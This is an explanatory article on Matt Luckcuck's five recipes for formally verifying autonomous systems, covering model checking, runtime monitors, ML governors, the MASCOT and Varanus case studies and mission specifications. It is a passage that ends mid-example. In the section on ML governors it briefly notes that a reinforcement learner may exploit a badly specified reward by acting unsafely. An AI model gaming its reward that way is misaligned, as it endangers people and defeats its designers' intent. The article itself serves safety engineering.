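# Matt Luckcuck's "Five Recipes" for the formal verification of autonomous systems

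## The paper, its readers and the ideas it builds on

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Matt Luckcuck, is a position paper on checking autonomous systems, by which he means systems whose software makes decisions without human control. That software often controls a robot, so a wrong decision can injure a factory worker, a passenger in a driverless car or a pedestrian. Formal methods are mathematically defined techniques for stating how a system should behave and for reasoning about whether it does. People who work with these techniques often have to explain why anyone should use them on autonomous systems. Luckcuck answers with five "recipes", generic ways of applying formal methods to one part or aspect of such a system. He collected them from published work and his own projects, and the paper reports no new experiment.

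Luckcuck is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Nottingham. He previously worked at Liverpool and then Manchester on Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN), a British research hub, and some of the recipes grew out of that work. In 2019 he and the computer scientist Marie Farrell founded the Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems, which they describe as a venue for research on the verification problems specific to these systems.

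### Publication and readers

Luckcuck released the first version in December 2020 under the title "Another Tool in the Box". There he called the five items "tactics" and ended by offering them as an illustration of why formal methods belong among a developer's tools. In the June 2021 revision he renamed them "recipes" and, in the closing pages, described them as the start of a larger "cookbook". The new name sets a somewhat higher standard, since readers can fairly expect to be able to follow a recipe.

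The peer-reviewed article appeared online on 27 July 2021 and in print in April 2023, in the *Journal of Risk and Reliability* (Part O of the *Proceedings of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers*), volume 237, issue 2, pages 278 to 292. Citations therefore give either year, and Luckcuck (2023), *Using formal methods for autonomous systems*, is the same paper.

The paper opens with a question from people who doubt that formal methods are worth the trouble. Luckcuck thinks that old myths, some flattering and some hostile, still distort that discussion, and he cites two papers, from 1990 and 1995, that catalogued them. He also addresses developers of autonomous systems, whom he wants to work more closely with formal methods specialists. He often returns to the evidence that a regulator will want before approving a system, so engineers who must supply that evidence are clearly among his readers.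 His choice of an engineering risk journal over a computer science one suggests that he hoped to reach safety and reliability engineers in particular, though he does not say so.

He tells all of these readers that formal methods are "by no means, a panacea", and he recommends them alongside software testing, simulation and physical trials.

### Notations, approaches and recipes

Luckcuck distinguishes between notations, approaches and recipes. A notation is a language with an exact mathematical meaning. Examples are temporal logic, which expresses order in time with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), which describes a system by the sequences of events it may perform. An approach is a way of using a notation, for instance to search a model for errors or to watch a running program. A recipe applies one or more approaches to a part or aspect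 of an autonomous system.

One notation can serve several approaches. For example, a developer can write "the arm never moves while the cage door is open" in temporal logic, check a design against it, and later use it in a monitor on the finished robot.

The middle layer comes from an earlier survey. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) compared notations to kinds of brick and approaches to the kinds of building one can make from them. They searched Google Scholar in May 2018, examined 156 papers and kept 63. Model checking was by far the most common approach, with 32 entries against three each for theorem proving and runtime monitoring. The search covered only the first five pages of results, and some papers count under more than one approach, so the figures give a rough picture of what researchers preferred in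 the decade to 2018. They do not measure which approach works best. The survey also found that developers had no standard guidelines for choosing a formal method, and Luckcuck's recipes are a first attempt to supply some guidance.

The paper is about verification, which Luckcuck distinguishes from validation, following the software engineer Barry Boehm and the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge, a standard guide to the profession. Verification means checking that a team is building the product right, so that it meets its specification, while validation means checking that the team is building the right product, one that fulfils its purpose. Suppose a specification requires a delivery robot to stop half a metre from any obstacle. Formal verification may establish that it always does, but if half a metre is too little when a toddler steps sideways, the robot is still dangerous even though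 the proof is valid. Luckcuck estimates that deciding what to model and which properties to check takes about as much skill as designing good tests or simulations.

### Four approaches

**Model checking.** A model checker is a program that checks whether a model of a system satisfies a property by visiting every state the model can reach. If it finds no violation, the property holds for the whole model. Test runs cannot establish this because each run covers only one path.

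A small example comes from Halder, Proença and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of ROS-based Robotic Applications using Timed-Automata*. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is widely used open-source software for connecting the parts of a robot. A ROS program consists of nodes that publish messages to named channels, and each subscribing node holds incoming messages in a buffer of fixed size. If messages arrive faster than the node handles them, the buffer overflows. Halder and colleagues modelled this traffic for Kobuki, a small mobile robot, as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They then used the model checker UPPAAL to verify, for a selection of buffer sizes, that no overflow can occur. In temporal logic a property of this kind fits on one line:

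G (q ≤ N)

Here G means "at every moment", q is the number of waiting messages and N is the buffer's capacity. The model includes publishing rates and buffer sizes but not the robot's task, map or surroundings. This keeps the search small and means that the result covers only communication.

The main drawback of model checking is state space explosion. A model with n independent yes/no variables can have 2ⁿ states, so thirty variables allow more than a billion, and each additional variable doubles that number. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a team that needed about 10,000 megabytes of memory to check each safety property of a domestic assistant robot. One way to shrink a model of a swarm of identical robots is to record only how many robots are in each state, but this doesn't work if the robots differ.

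In **theorem proving**, a person states the property as a theorem about the system and constructs a proof, usually with software that checks the steps and finds some of them. A proof can cover all values of a variable at once, so it works for infinitely many states, including those described by continuous quantities such as position and speed. Stefan Mitsch and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that a ground robot keeps a sufficient distance from stationary and moving obstacles. According to the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, the software carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

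The other 15% point to the drawbacks. Luckcuck judged in 2021 that theorem proving may take longer to learn than the other approaches, and that its results may be harder to explain to people without a mathematical background. Model checking is easier to explain, because most people can follow the sentence "the program looked at every state".

**Runtime verification.** Developers use the first two approaches mostly before a system goes into service. In runtime verification, a monitor compares events from the real system with a formal specification, either while the system runs (online) or afterwards from logs (offline). If the system's behaviour violates the specification, the monitor may record the failure or alert a person. In runtime enforcement, it blocks or replaces the offending behaviour.

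Luckcuck gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose developers used a model checker during design to verify that it always keeps a safe distance from other vehicles, given certain assumptions about traffic. On the road, a monitor checks those assumptions. If another vehicle is closer than the model allows, the verification result no longer applies, and the autonomous vehicle enters a safe stop mode.

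The monitor is usually simpler than the system it watches, so it is easier to analyse. It can often reuse a specification that the developers wrote for model checking, which saves work because writing specifications is the bottleneck in most applications of formal methods. But the monitor uses memory, processor time and sometimes network bandwidth. A predictive monitor reduces this overhead by using a model of the system's possible behaviour. It can pause when the model shows that a property will stay satisfied for a while, and it can also predict a violation in time to prevent it. Monitoring cannot guarantee in advance how the system will behave.

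In **formal synthesis**, software derives a controller, often a movement plan, from a formal specification of the task, whereas in the other approaches somebody builds the controller and then checks it. This helps when the task is more complicated than a list of places to visit. Luckcuck and colleagues describe one method that built a motion plan from a system of more than 1,000 states in about 3.5 seconds, which is fast enough that a robot might plan this way during operation.

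Many synthesis algorithms adapt model checking, so they are also prone to state space explosion. One remedy, which researchers demonstrated on a driverless car in an urban setting, is to plan only a short distance ahead and plan again on arrival. Synthesis also moves development effort earlier, into the specification. An error in the specification passes into the controller, and checking the controller against the same specification will not reveal it.

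### Inspectable decisions and an unpredictable world

How far these approaches apply depends on how the system makes decisions. Symbolic AI consists of explicit statements and rules, as in the logic programming language Prolog or in languages for programming software agents. People can read these rules and tools can analyse them, but someone has to write them first, and some problems are hard to express as rules. Sub-symbolic AI, such as a neural network, learns from data. It suits tasks like recognising objects, where nobody can say exactly how to reach the right answer, but its decisions are much harder to inspect. Developers check, for example, whether a network might classify two images differently when they look identical to a person.

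Luckcuck expects many systems to need both symbolic and learned AI. In safety-critical uses, he recommends symbolic AI for planning and high-level decisions, with learned components used only for the functions that need them, in an architecture that stops their errors from spreading. He suggests choosing an AI technique much as one would choose a person for the same job, by asking how to check the decisions and how much confidence the available checks deserve.

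Even a system with inspectable rules acts in a world that its designers could only approximate. The reality gap is the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world. Luckcuck regards the environment as arguably the biggest challenge from outside the system. In the literature that Luckcuck and colleagues surveyed, some researchers left the environment out of their models, and others assumed that it was static and known in advance. Others used probabilities, which helps with uncertainty, but the model checker still explores only behaviour that somebody thought to include. A proof about a robot in a model warehouse may therefore not hold in a real one. Luckcuck's main answer is runtime verification, as in the vehicle that stops when its assumptions about traffic fail.

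Luckcuck cites encouraging evidence that a rough model can still expose faults: of 33 bugs that occurred during a robot's field test, only one could not be reproduced in a low-fidelity simulation. The figures in the slides of Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues (2017), *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?*, are less striking. The team collected 33 fixed bugs from the development history of the navigation software for Mana, an outdoor robot, and reproduced 11 of them. They judged another 21 reproducible "in theory", including ten memory leaks and four bugs in a function that no longer existed. They judged the last one, a mechanical vibration when the robot turned on the spot, not reproducible.

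The study gives good reason to think that most of these navigation bugs did not depend on fine physical detail. But it does not show a simulator catching 32 of the 33 bugs, and its sample contains only faults that somebody had already noticed. Stronger evidence came later from the same French laboratory, LAAS-CNRS. *Software testing of stand-alone systems* describes parallel simulation and field tests of Oz, an agricultural robot. The simulation matched most of the failures seen in the field and exposed an unknown one that the manufacturer confirmed. Both results concern simulation, and Luckcuck and colleagues say only that "perhaps" simple formal models would do as well.

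Given these difficulties, Luckcuck asks developers to plan for verification from the start. They should make the decision-making components verifiable where they can, keep the number of opaque ones small, and put safeguards around any opaque component they can't avoid. He also considers it a waste to give up an advantage that programs can have over human drivers. Nobody can check every choice a human driver might make, but a suitably built program allows something close to that.

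### What a recipe contains

The five recipes cover verifying a system's executive decisions (its high-level choices about what to do next), controlling machine learning components, verifying and enforcing safety claims, verifying tasks and missions, and setting logical barriers. Logical barriers are software limits on where a system may go or what it may decide.

Each recipe has a precondition and a target, which is the component or aspect that needs checking. For instance, the recipe for executive decisions requires a decision-maker that can be inspected, and the one for runtime enforcement requires an architecture in which a monitor can intercept commands. Luckcuck then names suitable approaches and gives examples from the literature. He kept the descriptions generic so that they would fit many kinds of system, and most of the recipes apply to autonomous software without a robot body.

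Because the recipes are general, they have no ordered steps, no rule for choosing between tools and no estimate of the time or expertise a project will need. A team that adopts one must still pick a notation and decide how much of the world to model. As future work, Luckcuck proposes putting the recipes into practice to refine them.

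## Checking the decision-maker and restraining machine learning

In Luckcuck's Recipe 1, a program with readable rules makes the executive decisions, such as which waypoint to visit or whether to abandon a landing, and developers check that program before the system goes into service. Recipe 2 pairs each machine learning component elsewhere in the system with a governor, which keeps the component's output within set limits.

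### How a BDI agent chooses, and how AJPF checks it

The usual candidate for the executive is a BDI agent, a program that chooses its actions using explicit data structures called beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are statements the program stores about itself and its surroundings, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has adopted to reach them.

In Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, a plan consists of a triggering event, a guard and a list of deeds. When an event occurs, such as a new belief from a sensor or a new goal, the agent looks for a plan with that trigger. If the plan's guard is true, the agent carries out the deeds, which may send a command, add or delete beliefs, or set further goals. In one plan for a pilotless aircraft, the trigger is the goal of dealing with an approaching object. The guard requires the agent to believe that the aircraft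 is in normal flight. The deeds replace the current direction with "right" and switch the aircraft to emergency avoidance.

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for such programs, built on Java PathFinder from NASA's Ames Research Center. The engineer supplies the agent's code, a stand-in for the sensors and other equipment, and a property to check. AJPF runs the code step by step and tests the property in every state. Because it runs the agent's own code, nobody has to write a separate model of the agent.

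Often several things could happen next. For example, a sensor may or may not report another aircraft. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that the underlying Java virtual machine keeps backtrack points where this happens. AJPF follows one possibility until the run ends, then returns and tries the next. It also recognises states it has already visited, which saves work, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes. If the property fails anywhere, AJPF stops and prints the steps that led to the failure.

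Here is one such property in plain words: whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on, it also believes that its direction is to the right. In temporal logic this becomes

G ( B(object approaching) → B(direction right) )

where G again means "at every moment", B means "the agent believes" and the arrow means "if ... then".

### The pilotless aircraft

This property comes from the study that Luckcuck uses as his main example. The manufacturer of an ordinary aircraft does not have to certify the pilot, because a qualified crew will fly it. Once software makes the pilot's decisions, somebody has to show that those decisions are acceptable too. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) proposed checking these decisions against the Rules of the Air, which the UK Civil Aviation Authority publishes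 for human pilots.

The rules run to about 15,000 words, and some depend on notions such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. The team formalised three:

- Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft may not taxi without permission.

The head-on rule and the aerodrome rule can conflict, which is partly why the team chose them.

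The team first wrote the decision-maker as a simple set of reactions. Checking it with SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, took milliseconds. They then wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, and checking a single rule with AJPF took minutes or hours. Both versions obeyed all three rules. To test whether AJPF would catch a realistic programming mistake, the team removed the priority that the agent gave to avoiding collisions over navigating. The aircraft began to turn right and then turned left, and AJPF reported a violation of the head-on rule.

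They also tried a case in which obeying the rule is dangerous. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would greatly increase the risk of a collision. The team gave the agent extra plans so that it would turn left in this situation. The agent then violated the original property, so they rewrote the property to depend on the other aircraft's intention, and the agent passed again. They needed knowledge of flying to decide which version of the rule was right, because the model checker could not determine that.

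Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extended the work to 23 properties. Some came from interviews about airmanship, the competent behaviour that the written rules leave out, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. They combined three rules about avoiding collisions into one formula: if the agent believes that there is an intruder aircraft, it will eventually believe that it has entered emergency avoidance. The formula omits the right turn, which they assumed the route planner would choose and the flight controls would carry out. It also sets no deadline, so the result is much weaker than the rules it represents.

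To check the rule that aircraft must stay 500 feet apart, the team needed a model that included distances. They modelled one head-on encounter at constant altitude and had AJPF vary the range of the aircraft's sensor from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The agent kept the required distance at every range. With the longest range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but only 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator. In the model, the aircraft could change heading instantly. After the team added a realistic rate of turn, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet, and the agent still kept the required distance at every range. The change reduced the gap between model and simulator from 309 feet, which was nearly as large as the simulator's 320-foot margin above the required distance, to 109 feet.

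More physical detail can also make a check less thorough. A crude model in which an alert may or may not arrive covers both possibilities. In a more detailed model of particular flight paths, the alert might never occur, so AJPF would never check the agent's response to it.

The most persuasive result is that AJPF found a bug nobody had planted. One property required the agent to delete every fuel reading eventually, so that an old reading could not remain beside a new one. AJPF found a violation in under six minutes. The agent received fuel updates at three points in a flight but deleted them at only two, so it could hold two different fuel levels at once and might approve a route it didn't have enough fuel for. The flight simulations had missed this because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. After a one-line correction, the check passed in just under two hours. It covered only a few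 hundred states, which shows how slow it is to check real code this way.

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) judges that formalising all the Rules of the Air would be impractical, because many passages have several interpretations. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this kind of analysis necessary but not sufficient for confidence in autonomous aircraft. Both assessments seem fair, because the study checked one component against a selection of rules on a virtual aircraft.

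The method carries over to other machines. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), a Gwendolen agent makes the high-level decisions for an inspection robot, and AJPF checks that the agent keeps the guarantees in its contract with the robot's other parts. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2022), Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell propose another use for readable plans, in a system they had not yet built. A nuclear inspector could ask a robot "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report which rule prevented it.

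### Choosing the least bad option

Some situations offer no acceptable choice. An aircraft losing power over a town may have to land on a road or in a park, so the property "never endanger people on the ground" fails whatever the agent does. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, gave a BDI agent a policy for comparing plans and verified that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. It carries out a plan only if it knows of no available plan that ranks higher under the policy. Luckcuck regards this as an advance on systems that only label each choice ethical or unethical.

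Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used a separate governor that assesses a robot's options and removes all but the most ethical.

The proof takes the ranking as given. If the policy ranks a damaged building as worse than an injured pedestrian, AJPF will confirm that the agent protects the building. The agent also compares only the plans it has, so it can pass verification even if there is a better plan that nobody supplied. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and they doubt that collecting values from the people affected is enough to guarantee a correct system. Formal verification can therefore show that an agent applies a policy consistently, but people still have to justify the policy.

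### False readings and learned executives

AJPF checks what an agent does given its beliefs, and Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors were always accurate. If the sensor misses an oncoming aircraft, the agent never believes that an object is approaching. The "if" part of the head-on property is then false, so the property holds even if the two aircraft collide. Sensors can also report things that aren't there. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, describes a system that detects a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road.

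Luckcuck acknowledges the problem and recommends adding runtime checks for extra assurance. These help only if the monitor has information that the agent lacks. A monitor that reads the same faulty sensor as the agent won't detect the fault. It needs a second sensor, or at least a rule about what is physically plausible, such as that a nearby aircraft cannot vanish between one reading and the next. Luckcuck doesn't discuss this requirement, which matters a great deal in practice.

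An executive that is itself a learned model is harder to verify, because a neural network has no plans or guards for AJPF to examine. For such systems, Luckcuck suggests Recipe 3, in which a monitor checks safety claims while the system runs.

With that fallback, a monitor may block a forbidden manoeuvre, but the developers don't learn beforehand how often the executive will attempt one. A monitor also can't establish that the executive will ever finish its job. It can detect when a robot breaks the rule "never cross the fence", but it can't detect a violation of "eventually complete the inspection", because the robot might still complete it later.

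Farrell and colleagues note that learned systems typically scale better than symbolic ones, and developers are most likely to want a learned executive for tasks too varied for hand-written plans. Its decisions are also hardest to predict in those tasks, so Recipe 1 cannot be used where it would be most useful.

### A governor for machine learning

Recipe 2 is for systems whose executive is separate from machine learning but depends on it for information, as when a planner relies on a vision classifier. Luckcuck lists three ways the machine learning component can go wrong. It may fit its training data too closely and do badly on real data. It may encounter a rare event that was missing from the training data. Or, if it learns from rewards, it may exploit a badly specified reward by doing something unsafe.

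The governor takes its name from the mechanical devices that regulate engines. It checks each output, or a sequence of outputs, against a specification. Luckcuck considers it essential that the governor can stop an incorrect output before it reaches the rest of the system. If the planner receives the classifier's messages directly and the governor only gets a copy, the governor can report a mistake but can't keep it from reaching the planner. For the same reason, he says that developers should not link machine learning directly to actuators such as motors and brakes.

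His example is a driverless car that meets a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. This combination may not have appeared in the classifier's training data, and its output may alternate between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". If the classifier has not settled on one answer within a given time, the governor makes the car slow down and prepare to stop.

Luckcuck gives no figures, but some illustrative ones show what the rule involves. Suppose the classifier produces ten labels a second and counts as settled after five identical labels in a row. The rule could then be

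G ( detected → F≤1s (settled or braking) )

where F≤1s means "at some moment within one second". The labels run pedestrian, pedestrian, bicycle, pedestrian, bicycle, and so on, without five in a row. After one second, the governor makes the car brake.

At 10 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres during the second the governor waits. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 10 metres to stop, so a pedestrian first detected 30 metres away is safe. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 37.5 metres in total and hits the pedestrian. To prevent this, the governor would have to act in under half a second, roughly the time the classifier takes to settle on a classification. A governor can therefore enforce its rule perfectly and still fail to prevent a collision because the time limit is wrong, but a limit short enough for high speeds may make the car brake for almost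 everything.

### Building the governor

A developer could write the governor as ordinary monitoring code. Luckcuck objects that this only shifts verification from the learned component to the monitor, which is probably simpler but still needs checking. He prefers formal runtime enforcement, in which a formal specification defines the permitted outputs. The specification is unambiguous, and developers can verify it separately.

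This is a good argument for a precise rule that people can inspect. Luckcuck is less convincing when he describes the permitted limits themselves as "provably correct", because no proof about the governor can show that one second is short enough on a real road. The code that turns camera output into a "settled" event also needs checking, even when software generates the rest of the monitor from the specification.

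Luckcuck names three existing ways to build a governor:

Piergiuseppe Mallozzi and colleagues developed **WiseML**, a runtime verification framework for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. WiseML enforces invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every step. They demonstrated it on a system learning to explore an unknown environment. Trial and error is risky there because the learner may have to make a dangerous move to discover that it is dangerous.

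A **shield** is an enforcer generated automatically from a safety property. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. The shield checks each action the learner chooses and replaces any that would violate the property. For example, if a robot must not fall down a staircase and needs two steps to stop, the shield has to intervene two steps from the edge. It therefore needs some model of how the robot moves, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model.

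ROSMonitoring works with the Robot Operating System (ROS). A developer can place a monitor between two nodes and have it drop any message that breaks a formal specification. This meets the interception condition as long as no other route carries the same messages.

Farrell and colleagues report two later studies with ROSMonitoring. The first used a robotic arm for capturing space debris, with 20 formalised requirements on things such as collisions and contact force. The researchers injected faults, and the monitors detected them. Tests on physical equipment also revealed limitations that had not appeared in simulation, where the requirements had seemed satisfied. The second study monitored the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse. These results support ROSMonitoring as a detector but provide little evidence of how a robot behaves when the monitor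 withholds a message.

That behaviour can matter as much as detection. If the governor in the driverless car just dropped the classifier's wavering labels, the planner might treat the road as empty. The car needs a replacement command, such as "slow down", which a shield can supply but a simple message filter cannot.

### When the classifier is confidently wrong

The timed rule catches a classifier that keeps changing its answer. Luckcuck does not discuss a classifier that is consistently wrong, such as one that labels the pedestrian a "plastic bag" ten times a second with 99 per cent confidence. The governor would accept this label because it is stable and would also pass the other simple check he suggests, a minimum confidence, at any reasonable threshold.

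A better governor would restrict what the car may do on the basis of a label. It could forbid driving into any solid object that radar detects, whatever the classifier calls it. It could also require more evidence for labels that would be more dangerous if wrong. Farrell and colleagues note that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign, so a governor might accept "stop" at once but require confirmation from a map before accepting "30". Both remedies rely on information from outside the classifier, much as a runtime monitor needs a second source to detect a false sensor reading.

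### A BDI agent as a safety shell

The advice to keep machine learning away from actuation is difficult to follow when a learned model is the controller. Farrell and colleagues include an architecture for this case, "BDI for Safety Shells", in which a BDI agent acts as an independent safety system beside the learned controller. The agent intercepts unsafe actions and issues commands to compensate for them.

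This arrangement relaxes Recipe 1, because the learned controller now chooses what to do from moment to moment. It preserves the important part of Recipe 2, because the controller's commands reach the hardware only if the agent allows them. AJPF could then check the agent's plans, for example to confirm that the agent always intervenes when it believes a person is too close. This guarantee would not require verifying the neural network, though the agent would still need accurate beliefs about where people are.

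Farrell and colleagues give the example of a nuclear inspection robot with an intelligent safety system that runs in parallel with its control software, because industry practice requires independence and redundancy. The supervised software is a self-adaptive control system, which they do not describe as a learned model, so the example supports the general layout more than its use with machine learning. They also list formalising and verifying such patterns as future work.

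The shell must be strict enough to prevent harm without making the controller useless. Farrell and colleagues warn that constraining autonomy badly can produce a system that is safe only because it is "no longer meaningfully autonomous". A robot that stops whenever its learned controller outputs an unfamiliar action would satisfy many safety properties but might never complete an inspection.

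## Safety claims, missions and logical barriers

In Recipe 3, developers take the rules that Recipe 2's governors need from the system's own safety documents. These contain claims about how the system limits its behaviour, for example that a robot keeps a minimum distance from obstacles, or that a laser cutter fires only when it points into the cutting zone. Developers turn the claims into a formal specification and monitor the running system against it. If the monitor can intercept commands, it can also enforce the claims.

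### From a safety document to a monitor

*Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (Luckcuck, 2021) applies this process to MASCOT, a set of robotic arms for remote work inside the Joint European Torus, a nuclear fusion reactor in England. An operator moves one pair of arms, and a second pair inside the reactor copies the movements. A planned upgrade, MASCOT 6, added an autonomous mode for repetitive jobs. When the arms in the reactor move by themselves, the operator's pair moves too and could hit the operator. The safety design therefore has the operator select hands-on or autonomous mode with a foot pedal, and it sets the autonomous speed limit at half the hands-on limit.

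The first step is to model the safety subsystem by hand. Luckcuck wrote a CSP process for each of its main components. The document's instruction to start a protective stop if the arms exceed the speed threshold became

speed?s : UnsafeSpeeds → protective_stop

which means that a speed reading s from the set of unsafe speeds leads to a protective stop. The whole model ran to about 810 lines and had 321 states and 804 transitions between them. Luckcuck simplified some details. For example, the design monitors three joints on each arm, but the model has a single speed reading.

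In the second step, FDR, a model checker for CSP, checks the model against the requirements. Each requirement is also a small process. One says that pressing the pedal is the only way to enter hands-on mode:

PEDAL = pedal_pressed → enter_hands_on_mode → PEDAL

FDR checks that the safety subsystem never does anything this process forbids. It also checks for general faults such as deadlock, where two components wait for each other forever.

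Luckcuck found a deadlock of this kind, caused by a gap in the safety design. If the arms move too fast in autonomous mode, the component that monitors speed should stop them, but the operator could press the pedal first. The mode and its speed limit would then start to change after the system had recorded an unsafe speed but before it had reached a safe state. The MASCOT team confirmed that this behaviour was wrong, and Luckcuck added a process to the model that gives the speed check priority.

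The third and fourth steps cover monitoring. A tool called Varanus reads events from the system or from a log and translates them into the model's events, using a mapping that the developers write for each system. It then uses FDR to check whether the model could have produced the same sequence. MASCOT 6 was still in development, so Luckcuck built test sequences from old logs and conversations with the team. In two of them the arms exceeded the speed limit and tried to continue, and Varanus reported the violations at the 84th and 66th of 193 events. It checked each constructed mission in 0.16 seconds or less.

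Those times are for finished logs. When Varanus received one mission event by event, as it would from a running robot, it needed 6.8 seconds instead of 0.15, because FDR rechecked the entire sequence after each new event. According to the Autonomy and Verification research group's website, the existing MASCOT did not yet produce the data needed to monitor the safety properties. The case study is therefore good evidence that modelling a safety document is useful, because doing so exposed a fault in a real design, but it provides little evidence about monitoring a real robot.

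*Varanus* (Luckcuck, Ferrando and Faruq, 2025) largely solved the speed problem. The new version of the tool builds a graph of the model's states once and then follows one transition per event, which takes about 0.0004 seconds. The team tested it on a simulated rover that inspects five waypoints in a nuclear waste store and must return to the entrance if it detects medium or high radiation. Varanus accepted a correct log of 243 events and caught all three faults that the team then introduced into the log: the rover carrying on after a high reading, moving before it received the inspection command, and moving to waypoint 5 after a command to inspect waypoint 3. The team again used logs because connecting the tool to the running simulation was difficult.

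A developer must also decide how Varanus handles events that the model doesn't contain. In strict mode it treats them as errors, and in permissive mode it ignores them. The team used permissive mode because the rover produces many irrelevant events. This is practical, but the monitor can't flag any dangerous action that the modeller forgot to include.

### Can prediction prevent a violation?

If a monitor reports a violation only after it happens, the report may come too late. In the recipe, Luckcuck suggests using predictive runtime verification to predict and prevent violations, with the formalised safety documents as the predictive model. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a tool that makes it possible to assess this idea.

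The tool has two stages. First, Varanus checks that the events so far fit the CSP model. If they do, a second monitor considers every way in which the model could continue and compares these futures with a property in temporal logic. After each event, the tool returns one of four verdicts:

- **Rejected:** the events do not fit the model.
- **True:** the property holds in every future that the model allows.
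- **False:** the property fails in every future that the model allows.
- **Inconclusive:** the property holds in some of these futures and fails in others.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the tool on the same nuclear-store rover. On a normal mission, the tool concluded, eight events before the rover reported the mission complete, that the rover would visit all five waypoints. After a high radiation reading, it concluded, two events before the rover reported an abort, that the rover could no longer complete the mission. Monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event on average.

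The eight-event gain is less impressive than it sounds, because an ordinary monitor for the same property could also have given the verdict when the rover visited the last waypoint, since later events can't undo a visit. The two-event gain does come from prediction. The events alone don't rule out that the rover will still finish, but the model shows that every remaining path ends in an abort. An operator could use the extra time to plan another inspection.

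Neither result predicts that the rover will do something unsafe. The predictions assume that the rover obeys the model, and Ferrando and colleagues state that the predictions do not cover unmodelled hardware or sensor failures. This is a serious problem for Luckcuck's suggestion, because developers in his workflow first verify that the model satisfies the safety requirements. Every future in the model is then safe, so a predictive monitor will return "true" for those requirements until the robot departs from the model, when the first stage rejects the event. To predict a violation, developers would also need to model what the robot might do wrong, such as how far it slides when it brakes.

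Speed is another obstacle. In tests on artificial, densely connected models, the tool took roughly 0.3 milliseconds per event for 10 states, 65 for 100 states and 700 for 200 states. Preparing the largest model took about six and a half minutes. Prediction accounted for nearly all of the extra time, since the first stage stayed below one millisecond. The MASCOT model has more states but far fewer connections between them, so these figures don't show how the tool would perform on it. Ferrando and colleagues suggest replacing the predictive component with a faster one. They leave enforcement, in which the tool would act on a negative verdict, to future work.

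### Checking that tasks fit together

Recipe 4 is about what the system has been told to do. Luckcuck defines a task as a collection of actions, such as moving to a waypoint, and a mission as a collection of tasks that achieves a goal, such as inspecting every waypoint on a map. A task's pre-condition is what must be true before it starts, and its post-condition is what it guarantees when it finishes. The usual notation is a Hoare triple,

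{P} task {Q}

which means that if P is true at the start and the task finishes, Q is true at the end.

Developers can use these conditions to check a mission before they write any code. Here is an invented mission for a robot that takes a sample from a waste drum:

| Task | Pre-condition | Post-condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the drum | Arm folded | Robot within half a metre of the drum, arm folded |
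| Swab the drum | Robot within half a metre of the drum | Sample sealed |
| Return to the entrance | Sample sealed, arm folded | Robot at the entrance |

The first task guarantees everything that the second needs. The second guarantees a sealed sample but not a folded arm. The robot has just extended its arm to reach the drum, so it might drive back with the arm out and knock over other drums. Tests of the separate tasks could easily miss this, because a tester would naturally start the return journey with the arm folded.

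The developers could insert a task that folds the arm. They could also add "arm folded" to the post-condition of the swabbing task, but then they must verify that the task's code folds the arm, because changing the post-condition in the table does not change what the code does.

Tasks can also fail, so Luckcuck asks developers to specify a fallback task that recovers or puts the system in a safe state. A fallback is useful only if its pre-condition still holds after the failure, which developers can check in the same way as the rest of the mission. For example, if the arm jams while extended, the robot can't fall back on returning to the entrance, because that task's pre-condition requires a folded arm. It could instead stop and call the operator, which it can do with its arm in any position.

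Luckcuck mentions two existing ways to build in such recovery. Sophrosyne, a mission language, lets developers write fallback actions. Some BDI agents can repair a failed plan with a planner that uses the pre- and post-conditions of the available actions.

### Mission patterns

Some requirements apply to a mission as a whole, such as the order in which a robot visits rooms. They are surprisingly easy to get wrong in temporal logic. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, give the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write

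F (kitchen ∧ F office)

where F means "at some moment, now or later" and ∧ means "and". But this formula also allows the robot to visit the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. To forbid that, the expert has to add a second condition:

F (kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen)

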